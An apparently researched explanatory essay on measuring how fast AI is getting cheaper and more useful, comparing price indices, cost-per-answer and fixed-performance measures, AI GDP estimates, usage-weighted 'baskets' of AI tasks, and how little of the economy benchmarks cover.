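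The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu has withdrawn. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance and estimates a much faster price decline, but the data are too sparse to test that estimate. Zhu's task prices include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's price frontier. A better index would require measuring token use every month while the models are on sale.

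### Two other indices

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, built an earlier index for the OECD that also covers images and audio. It fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which Zhu converts to a log rate of 0.88 a year, or an annual fall of 58%. This rate is close to Zhu's highest estimate, but the OECD's period ends in the month Zhu's begins. The OECD index also takes its weights from an assumed pattern of demand rather than from records of use.

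The OECD's *AIKoD data* defines quality differently for each type of model. A text model's quality is a weighted sum of its results on several levels of test, while an image model's is its Elo rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For a model that transcribes speech, quality is 1 minus the share of words it gets wrong. If such a model's error rate fell from 8% to 4%, its quality would rise from 0.92 to 0.96, a gain of about 4%, but someone correcting the transcripts would have half as many errors to fix.

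Bontadini and colleagues want to know how fast AI is becoming cheaper relative to other things firms can buy, since a falling price encourages firms to use more of it. A firm that pays by the token is in effect renting software and computers. In a competitive market, this rental price should fall at the same rate as the price of the software and equipment themselves. Their April 2026 draft therefore tracks the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price per token fell at a trend rate of 24.5% a year, or 38.5% a year when each price is divided by the model's ECI score.

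They reject hedonic methods because AI has no stable list of features comparable to a computer's memory or speed. But dividing by the ECI creates a worse problem, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. With Epoch's choice of zero, GPT-5 counts as 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, GPT-5 would count as 67% better. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because its results don't change when the scale is shifted.

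The draft's data also need checking. The draft dates GPT-5 to January 2026, five months after the model was released. Its index values imply that GPT-5 is about 30% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is twice the difference in Epoch's scores.

The two papers also treat DeepSeek-R1 in opposite ways. Bontadini and colleagues exclude its very low launch price because they see it as a new competitor's attempt to break into the market. In Zhu's index, the model accounts for about a third of the fall in February 2025. Excluding the launch price makes sense for estimating the trend in underlying costs. But buyers could get the model at that price, whatever DeepSeek's motives, so an index of the prices buyers face should include it.

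| Index | Period | Yearly fall | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, main estimate | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 0.51 |
| André and colleagues | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% | 0.88 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | March 2023 to March 2026 | 38.5% | 0.49 |

The first and last rates are similar but have different causes, so neither independently confirms the other. In Zhu's index, better models account for the whole fall. In Bontadini and colleagues' index, more than half of the fall comes from lower prices per token, partly because the series starts with GPT-4 at $45 per million tokens.

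### What official statistics do

No official index tracks the price of AI models at constant quality. The closest one in the US covers consumer software, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it with the matched-model method and no quality adjustment. This used to work reasonably well, because shops discounted the old version of a program when a new one came out. But with a subscription, the provider improves the product continuously, so there is no old version to discount.

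*Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, examines a sudden rise in this index. The index had fallen by about 5% a year for decades, but from November 2025 to March 2026 it rose by about 20%, an annualised rate of 73.1%. The category makes up only 1.2% of the Fed's main measure of underlying inflation, yet it added two-thirds of a percentage point to that measure's annualised rate.

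Part of the rise came from flash drives, which the consumer price index puts in the same category as software. Demand for memory chips from AI data centres had made flash drives about 70% more expensive. The spending category that the index is supposed to adjust contains no flash drives. Removing their estimated effect reduces the annualised rise from 73.1% to 52%.

Changes in use can also look like inflation. Suppose a subscription rises from $10 to $12 because customers now run twice as many AI queries, each of which costs the provider money. The index records a 20% price increase, although the price per query has fallen by 40%.

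To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on a range of benchmarks. The average score improved by a relative 39.4% over the four months. They assumed that a quarter of this improvement, or 9.85%, reached ordinary consumer software, which is equivalent to 32.6% a year. They estimate that software prices rose at an annual rate of 74.3%, so the quality-adjusted rise is 1.743/1.326 − 1, or 31%. Software makes up about 70% of the index in their estimate, so it contributes 22 percentage points to the index's adjusted annual rise.

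The result would be 1.1% if half of the improvement reached consumers, and a fall of about 25% if all of it did. A plausible adjustment could therefore remove most of the surge, but the result depends almost entirely on the share of the improvement that reaches consumers, which nobody has measured. The 39.4% figure is no more reliable, because relative gains depend on how low the first score was. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, the score rose by 129% on AutomationBench and by 1% on BrowseComp.

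The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, has since changed how it adjusts consumer spending on software for inflation. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the update of 30 September 2026 replaces the consumer price index for this category with a combination of that index and two others, which cover game publishing and online hosting. The combination matches the category's contents better but adds no new adjustment for quality.

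In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest experimental software price indices that use benchmark scores, user ratings or usage data to measure quality. They point out that if fine-tuning doubles what a model can do for a firm at the same cost, current statistics record no extra output. The same happens when a company adds AI features to an office program without raising its price.

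### Is a benchmark-based price index circular?

One objection to all these indices is that they rely on the benchmark scores they are meant to improve on. If higher-scoring models aren't more useful, dividing prices by scores won't measure usefulness either.

Market prices provide a partial answer. Zhu's regression uses benchmarks to measure each model's capability and prices to determine how much an extra unit of capability counts. If buyers didn't care about the skills that benchmarks test, sellers would struggle to charge more for models with higher scores. The regression would then put little value on capability, and even a large rise in scores would hardly affect the index. Zhu finds that more capable models do cost more, though the premium has shrunk. The other approaches lack this check. Bontadini and colleagues count a model with a 10% higher ECI score as 10% better whatever buyers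 pay, and Barbarino and colleagues have to assume how much of the improvement reaches users.

This answer is incomplete because high-scoring models may cost more only because they are expensive to run, and a posted price doesn't show that anyone pays it. A more serious problem is that prices can't correct scores that are too high for a whole generation of models. In the earlier worked example, where models C and D replaced A and B at the same prices, the index fell by 50% because each new model was one unit better than the one it replaced. If leaked test answers had instead raised both scores by one unit without any real improvement, buyers would get what they got before. But D would still be better than C and cost twice as much, so the regression would estimate the same value for capability and report the same 50% fall.

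Evidence from outside the benchmarks could rule this out, but there is little of it. Zhu's capability estimates agree fairly well with the rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers (the correlation is 0.70 across 69 models). As Zhu says, however, almost any competent measure would pass this test, which checks the order of the models but not how far apart they are. Two benchmarks in the data, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, consist of paid work, but they have scores for only 11 and 12 models, so they hardly affect the scale.

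The error can also go the other way. As with the accountant's reports, usefulness can jump while scores barely rise, and the index would then understate the fall in the price of useful work. The objection therefore shows that the 40% figure applies to the price of doing well on benchmarks and that its relation to the price of useful work is unknown, but not that the figure is too high.

User ratings, which Makridis and Brynjolfsson also suggest, would avoid this circularity, but they measure perceived usefulness and may be higher for answers that are merely pleasant to read. Bontadini and colleagues suggest another approach, based on how companies have begun to charge for AI agents. They note that Salesforce charges for its customer service agent by the conversation, and they propose dividing such prices by the share of tasks an agent can complete without human help.

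They expect to take that share from benchmarks, but a firm could calculate it from its own cases. If an agent costs $2 per conversation and resolves half of them, each resolved case costs $4. If it resolves 80% a year later at the same price, the cost per resolved case falls 37.5% to $2.50. The firm would have to check that customers got what they needed and that it hadn't started sending the agent easier cases.

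## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

A firm that needs a model of a certain standard, and no better, needs to know the lowest price of that standard today and how much that price has fallen. If the cheapest way to score 75% on a test cost $1 per question last year and costs 10 cents now, the price of that performance has fallen by 90%, regardless of how much the best models have improved.

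The quality-adjusted indices need a capability scale with equal steps, but tracking the price of a fixed level of performance only requires knowing which models reach the chosen score. This measure still depends on the test, so a cheap model that has memorised the answers will make the price appear to fall faster than it has.

### Price per token and cost per answer

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, so the answer costs half a cent. A new model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 5,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the customer pays for all of them. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost of an answer has doubled to 1 cent.

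Failed attempts also cost money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = C / R

Cost-of-pass is C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and R is the probability of a correct answer. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. One that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 12.5 cents, so it is cheaper per correct answer even though each attempt costs five times as much.

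The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a correct answer costs nothing. If a person must be paid $10 to check each attempt, the costs become (0.02 + 10)/0.1, or about $100, and (0.10 + 10)/0.8, or about $12.60. The better model then costs about an eighth as much, and its token price has little effect on the total.

A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass for that problem, so Erol and colleagues include a human expert as an alternative. They take the cost of the cheapest option for each problem and average these costs over all problems in a test. From May 2024 to February 2025, this average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024.

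These figures combine lower prices for problems AI could already solve with growth in the number of problems it can solve. Suppose an expert charges $10 per problem and models solve half of the problems for almost nothing, so the average cost is $5. If a new model solves half of the remaining problems at a similar price, the average falls to $2.50, although no problem that AI could already solve has become cheaper. The fitted curve also levels off toward a minimum cost, and the halving times apply only to the cost above that minimum, so the total cost falls more slowly than they suggest.

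### Following the cheapest model

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) made earlier estimates from prices per token. They used every record score on each of six benchmarks as a threshold. For each threshold, they went through the models in order of release and kept those that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these record-low prices.

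One of the thresholds is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for 50 cents a year later, and Phi 4 exceeded it for 12 cents in December 2024. On the fitted line, the price falls 40-fold a year. But 33% is a low bar, because each question has four options and guessing scores 25%.

Across all thresholds, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models because their long answers make the price per token misleading.

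The method can miss periods when prices don't change, because it records only new lows. Suppose a price drops in steps from $10 to $1 within six months and then stays there for 18 months. A line fitted to the record lows falls 100-fold a year, but the price fell by an average of about threefold a year over the two years.

Epoch AI's newer study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), uses the cost per question instead. Using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, it estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this result down into annual declines of 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles.

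Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a reasoning model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach it for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. The cost fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold, partly because models had only recently reached that score. Costs fall 75-fold a year when models have just reached a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

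### Cheaper performance and dearer record-holders

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run a model through an entire benchmark. They multiplied the tokens that each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest prices in archived pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main regression is:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

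Here t is time in years, so β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. This equation resembles the hedonic regression for token prices, but with a steady trend instead of separate month effects. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since an informed buyer would have had no reason to choose it.

In this sample, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the estimate is 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that costs rose. The rates also differ by score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

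Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper hardware and lower margins. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms.

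Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with the falling costs above. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in score takes a hundred times as much of it, setting a new record costs ten times more. For someone with a fixed budget for running the test, scores on GPQA Diamond improved roughly half as fast as the record scores did. The difference was smaller on the other two tests.

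### From token prices to 2,000% growth

Economists can use the price of a fixed level of performance to estimate how much AI a country produces. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) does this for the United States.

One estimate of spending on AI computing starts with the electricity that data centres use, works out how many hours of chip time it powers, and values those hours at rental prices. The result is $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. With little data on how the chips were used, the estimate assumes that half of the computing power went to inference (running models for users) and half to research and training.

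A price index for inference tracks the cheapest model in each performance tier on the marketplace OpenRouter from month to month. A new tier enters the index only in its second month, so the launch of a better and more expensive model doesn't register as a price rise. The price per token falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality a year later. But answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, so the price corrected for answer length falls by 94% a year.

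Spending on inference grew about 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so inference output grew about 39-fold. Physical computing power for training roughly tripled, and better algorithms made each unit of it nearly three times as productive, so training output grew 8.8-fold. The average of 39 and 8.8 is 23.9, or growth of 2,290%. The figure for 2025 is 2,271%.

The averaging method raises the result. A Fisher index, which combines the results from the first and second years' spending weights, would give 18.5-fold growth, or about 1,750%, for the same two components.

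The price index matters more. The figures imply that a unit of physical computing power produced about 12 times as much inference output each year. If it produced only three times as much, in line with the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, inference output would have grown about ninefold a year instead of 39-fold. It would have grown fourfold a year using the 40% annual price fall for the whole market in the November 2026 version of Zhu's paper. Korinek and McKelvey are right that growth would be extraordinary even if their adjustment were too large, but over two years, ninefold annual growth multiplies output by about 90, while 39-fold growth multiplies it by about 1,500.

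### An AI sector larger than the economy around it

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and human labour. AI GDP is the value of the island's AI services and newly trained models, minus the value of those imports.

| AI GDP | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
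| At 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1,132 billion | $31,213 billion |

US GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023 and roughly $29 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices. On this measure, the AI sector produced more in 2025 than the entire US economy, which includes it. One more year of growth at the same rate would raise the sector's output above $800 trillion, several times world output.

The absurdity comes from the choice of base year. According to their index, real AI GDP rose 744-fold in two years. Multiplying the 2023 figure of $42 billion by 744 gives $31 trillion for 2025 at 2023 prices, while dividing the 2025 figure of $251 billion by 744 gives $0.3 billion for 2023 at 2025 prices. The growth rate and the actual size of the sector are the same in both cases.

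The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. People would not have bought that much at those prices, and sellers did not earn $31 trillion from it. The calculation applies the 2023 price to every answer, but in 2023 people bought far fewer answers and presumably used them where they were worth most. Similarly, valuing all of today's transistors at 1970s prices would give an enormous figure that is a poor measure of their importance to the economy.

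So the index can show how quickly the volume of AI output grows at constant benchmark performance, but not how much that output is worth to people or how large the sector is relative to the rest of the economy. Current prices are the better guide to the sector's relative size. The $251 billion is less than 1% of US GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey compare it to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

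They also calculate an upper limit for the effect on the whole economy. If all of the quality improvement passed directly into final goods and services, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't believe errors in measuring AI are large enough yet to change the headline figures materially, but they worry that this could change if AI starts to replace human labour rather than complement it.

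The largest uncertainty they acknowledge is the link between benchmark performance and economic value, since people may use overpowered models for simple tasks or use AI where it brings little benefit. Their method also combines spending estimated from computing costs with an index of selling prices, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay roughly constant. However, because free chatbots also consume computing power, the method counts free use, which price indices leave out.

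### Why the published rates differ

The published rates of decline range from less than 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The table also gives them as log rates, because a 13-fold fall and a 50-fold fall look similar as percentages (92% and 98%). One estimate in the table comes from CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post based on Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task.

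| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Times cheaper per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, median | Cheapest model, per token | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 50 | 3.91 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, uncorrected | Cheapest model in each tier, per token | 2023 to 2025 | 35 | 3.56 |
| CatalystNeuro | Fixed performance, per task | Year to August 2026 | 30 | 3.40 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | Cheapest model or human expert, per correct answer | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5 | 3.20 |
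| Korinek and McKelvey, corrected | Same as above, adjusted for longer answers | 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest model, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13 | 2.56 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Best-value models, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7 | 2.46 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Best-value models, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 | 1.67 |
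| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Best-value models, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 | 1.54 |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Cheapest model or human expert, per correct answer | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| André and colleagues (OECD) | Whole market, quality-adjusted | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Zhu, November 2026 version | Whole market, per token, quality-adjusted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
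| Bontadini and colleagues | 21 leading models, per token, divided by capability score | March 2023 to March 2026 | 1.6 | 0.49 |

The last three rows cover the whole market or a set of leading models, while the others follow the cheapest or best-value options. Suppose ten companies charge $10 for the same performance and an eleventh enters the market at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%, but an index that gives every listing the same weight falls by only 19%. The 90% figure is closer to what customers experience if nearly all of them switch to the newcomer, but even 19% overstates the drop in what they pay if they stay because switching is difficult.

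This probably explains only part of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues include the models that offer poor value, their log rate for GPQA Diamond falls from 1.67 to 1.33, which is still more than twice Zhu's revised rate of 0.51. Zhu's data also begin later, and the treatment of uncertain capability scores lowers Zhu's estimate.

When answers are getting longer, the price per token falls faster than the price per answer. In Korinek and McKelvey's data, correcting for this lowers the log rate of decline by 0.79. Cottier and colleagues checked six of their own trends and found that the cost of running the tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the trend where the two differed most, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. However, their sample excluded the reasoning models that write the longest answers.

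It is less clear how the period studied affects the measured rates. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their rates are lower partly because they left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Yet when Cottier and colleagues dropped the data from before 2024, their median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. The number of models more likely explains the gap. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many per benchmark, and a line fitted to only four or five record-low prices can easily be too steep.

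Prices fall fastest for performance that models have only just reached, so an average over many new thresholds will show a faster decline than one over old thresholds. Korinek and McKelvey use a Fisher index for prices too, which weights performance tiers by spending. Roodman and Bye average over benchmark scores, so their 13-fold figure describes the price decline for a typical score rather than the change in a typical customer's bill.

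### Is a cheaper old ability progress?

Sometimes price alone keeps people from using an ability that a model already has. Suppose a firm has 100,000 old contracts, and checking each for a certain clause is worth 5 cents. At 30 cents per contract, the firm would spend $30,000 to gain $5,000, so it doesn't do the job. At 0.04 cents per contract, the job costs $40, and the firm comes out almost $5,000 ahead even though the model is no better at reading contracts. CatalystNeuro's post makes the same point about reading every scientific paper on a topic, which requires running a good enough model thousands of times but doesn't require the best model available.

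Falling costs also let more people benefit from new abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord sees the cost of long reasoning as a lasting burden because, unlike the cost of training, it recurs with every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, treats lower cost as a second kind of improvement, alongside smarter models.

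The argument against using falling prices to measure usefulness is that many users already pay very little. If a lawyer pays 80 cents in tokens for a draft contract and spends 20 minutes checking it, a tenfold price cut saves her 72 cents and no time. A model that made fewer mistakes at the old price would help her more.

The savings from a steady fall in price also shrink. A firm that spends $1,000 a year on a fixed amount of AI work saves $923 when the price falls 13-fold. The next 13-fold fall saves it $71, and the one after that saves less than $6. The price falls by the same factor each year, but the benefit of each further fall almost disappears unless the firm finds new uses for AI.

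A lower price for an old ability is therefore real progress for people who can use more of its output without much checking, and close to worthless for people limited mainly by their own time. Sales records could show which group is larger. If customers buy many times more answers of the same standard after a price cut, the old price had been limiting how much they bought. If they buy the same number and keep the savings, or switch to a better model that costs as much as the old one did, they had little use for more of the old performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the models in their data stayed flat or rose, which they attribute to demand for better models. However, their data covered the models companies offered, not the ones people used.

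## Weighting progress by what people use AI for

A tenfold price cut saves very little for the lawyer whose draft costs 80 cents, and a higher score in research mathematics may help her even less. Statisticians who measure inflation weight each price by how much households spend on the item, so a 10% rise in rents moves the consumer price index more than a 10% rise in the price of matches. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested measuring AI progress the same way in *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, a July 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

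Cowen complains that many evaluations use hard problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, while people mostly bring AI fairly easy ones, such as ordinary legal advice, homework help, a travel plan or a change to a recipe. An index could weight each use by the time people spend on it. Cowen would prefer to weight it by willingness to pay, the most a user would give up to have it. Economists estimate this from surveys and experiments.

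He expected such an index to show "staggeringly high" progress since late 2022, much higher than the hard tests suggest. But he also expected future progress to be slower than most people think, because many everyday answers already have little room to improve. If a model already gives correct legal advice, for example, a more powerful one can't add much.

### How the weights change the result

Suppose a new model raises the success rate on everyday questions from 95% to 98%, and on research problems from 30% to 60%. Successes rise by 3.2% on everyday questions and by 100% on research problems. If everyday questions get 90% of the weight and research problems 10%, the average gain is 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 13%. With equal weights, it is about 52%.

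Counting failures instead reverses the comparison:

| | Everyday questions | Research problems | Average, weights 90 and 10 | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in successes | 3.2% | 100% | 13% | 52% |
| Fall in failures | 60% | 43% | 58% | 51% |

Everyday weights make the new model look far less impressive in the first row and slightly more impressive in the second. It is better to count failures when somebody has to find and fix every mistake, and successes when a wrong answer does no harm, as with a list of gift ideas.

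Averaging percentage gains can also overstate progress. If a user asks 90 everyday questions and 10 research questions, the old model gets 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 right and the new one gets 88.2 + 6 = 94.2 right. That is 6.4% more right answers, rather than the 13% that averaging gives. The 13% would apply if research questions already supplied a tenth of the benefit she gets from AI, but with the old model they supply only 3 of her 88.5 right answers.

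The new model may also change what she asks. Suppose she asks it about more research problems, and they make up 40 of her next 100 questions.

| Basket of 100 questions | Old model, right answers | New model, right answers | Gain in right answers | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 90 everyday, 10 research | 88.5 | 94.2 | 6.4% | 50% |
| After: 60 everyday, 40 research | 69.0 | 82.8 | 20% | 45% |

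The first row uses base-period weights, which reflect what people did before the improvement, so research that only the new model made worthwhile counts for little. The second row uses later-period weights, so the old model is scored on questions that people rarely asked it. But both rows hold the basket fixed while the model changes. Someone who logged only this user's success rate would see it fall from 88.5% to 82.8% and might conclude that the new model was worse, although it is better at both kinds of question.

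Cowen mentions both sets of weights and a more speculative third set, based on estimates of how people will use AI in five years. Researchers could then track how quickly today's models are improving at those uses.

### What people use AI for

OpenAI, Anthropic and the marketplace OpenRouter have all published data that could supply weights, but the resulting baskets have little in common.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests over that period (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the largest use, at 28.1%, and coding help is down to 4.6%. The data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI suggests in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* that technical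 work is probably moving to coding agents, so people may be doing more coding with AI even as coding's share of these messages falls.

Figures from different editions of OpenAI's usage data are hard to compare. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work has fallen from 51.6% of requests to 32.2%. But OpenAI's first large study, which *What ChatGPT Users Want* covers, put the work share at about 27% in 2025, so comparing that figure with the latest one would show work use rising. The share may have dipped and recovered, or OpenAI may have changed how it sorts messages. A change in sorting seems more likely, since *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) found that the rise in requests for information is also smaller in the new data than in the old.

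The latest Anthropic Economic Index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), sorts conversations with the company's model Claude by what they produce. Explanations account for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each used only seven days of data, so a sample from the week of the deadline could have given tax advice far too much weight.

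OpenRouter is a marketplace for AI models, and its data come mostly from software that sends requests to models automatically or on a developer's behalf. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Programming rose from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to about 50% in November.

| Data | What it counts | Some of the shares | What it leaves out |
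|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Messages | Advice 28.1%, writing 21.4%, coding 4.6% | Company accounts, Codex |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Conversations in Claude's chat service and its office agent, Cowork | Explanations 17%, documents 15%, guidance 11% | Claude Code, customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, November 2025 | Tokens | Programming about 50% | People who use AI companies' own apps |

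Suppose a new model is 20% better at coding and otherwise unchanged. Average progress is then 0.9% with the ChatGPT weights and 10% with the OpenRouter weights.

The two groups of users differ, and so does the unit used to measure usage. In Anthropic's work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. A basket weighted by tokens therefore gives building one app at least as much weight as 15 explanations.

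Weighting by spending would give another basket. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows that Chinese labs with open-weight models handled more than half of the tracked tokens by April 2026, but some of their competitors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. If one lab sells 60% of tokens at $1 per million and another sells the remaining 40% at $20, the second lab receives 93% of the spending.

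Outsiders can't easily build a better basket. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's usage data, but its own staff collected the data.

### Cowen's predictions since July 2025

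Nobody seems to have built the index that Cowen proposed, so the evidence on his predictions is indirect. His first prediction, that everyday progress was larger, also depends on whether the index counts successes or failures. Suppose that everyday success had risen from 60% to 95% since late 2022, and success on research problems from 2% to 30%. Everyday successes would have grown by 58% and research successes 15-fold. Growth in successes will almost always be larger on a test where models start near zero. But everyday failures would have fallen by 88%, compared with 29% for research. Cowen's claim makes more sense if the index counts failures, which ordinary users are also more likely to notice.

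One test of ordinary paid work fits the first prediction. Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations and training data, gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they scored about 37% on average. The 2024 model GPT-4o scored close to zero on the same tasks, GPT-5 scored about 69%, and the best models as of October 2026 score at or near 100%.

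The same result is some evidence against the second prediction, because much of the rise came after Cowen made it. But these tasks took most of the accountants between half an hour and three hours, so they are much harder than adapting a recipe. Now that models have reached 100%, the test can't measure further progress, which is what he expects to happen with everyday uses.

Models can still improve somewhat on easier questions. Even the best ones did noticeably worse on the simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam* when they had to be right consistently. And a small gain can matter a lot even when scores are already close to perfect, as it did for the accountant with the 20-step reports.

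The bigger problem for the second prediction is that the basket has changed. According to Anthropic, most use of Claude a year earlier was conversational, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Someone who used to ask how to contest a parking fine may now want the AI to gather the evidence and file the appeal. AI advice on parking fines may be nearly as good as it can get, but AI still has room to improve at doing the whole job. Cowen was probably right about the basket of 2025, and he allowed that baskets change, but a forecast for that basket is a poor guide to how much more useful AI will become to people who keep asking for more.

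### How little of the economy the benchmarks cover

An index also needs a success rate for every use in the basket. For the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge its own success from transcripts. This takes little effort and covers real use, but a transcript rarely shows whether the advice worked. Benchmarks are more reliable because they have answer keys or graders, but they exist for only a small part of the work people do.

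Mercor tried to measure how little of the country's work AI benchmarks cover in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026. It started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks. One task listed for lawyers, for instance, is to draft and review documents such as wills and leases. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each test question to the O*NET tasks it resembles. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it.

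Only 924 tasks, or 4.9%, meet that standard, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor combined these matches with another group's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, which also came from a language model. It concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

Benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill. For example, they test many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries do, although AI could help with both.

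Mercor has a commercial interest in this result because it makes benchmarks, and a map showing that most work lacks a benchmark is good advertising for them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and plans to sell evaluations to companies across the economy.

Several of Mercor's choices also make coverage look smaller, as it partly admits. The list of 29 is incomplete, and Mercor limited the number of benchmarks for each family of occupations. More importantly, it left out benchmarks on which the leading models already do very well. That makes sense for a company looking for gaps, but it removes the kind of task that Cowen wants to count. Mercor also left out benchmarks in which a model only answers questions or gives advice. Yet making decisions is the most common work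 use of personal ChatGPT accounts in the US, at 21.6% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). The 90% therefore includes work on which people have already tested AI.

Other errors run in the opposite direction. Five questions are very few for a task that a whole profession performs, and O*NET is incomplete. Stanford researchers who interviewed workers in six occupations found 79 tasks missing from it, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). That is about 13 per occupation, compared with the average of about 20 that O*NET lists.

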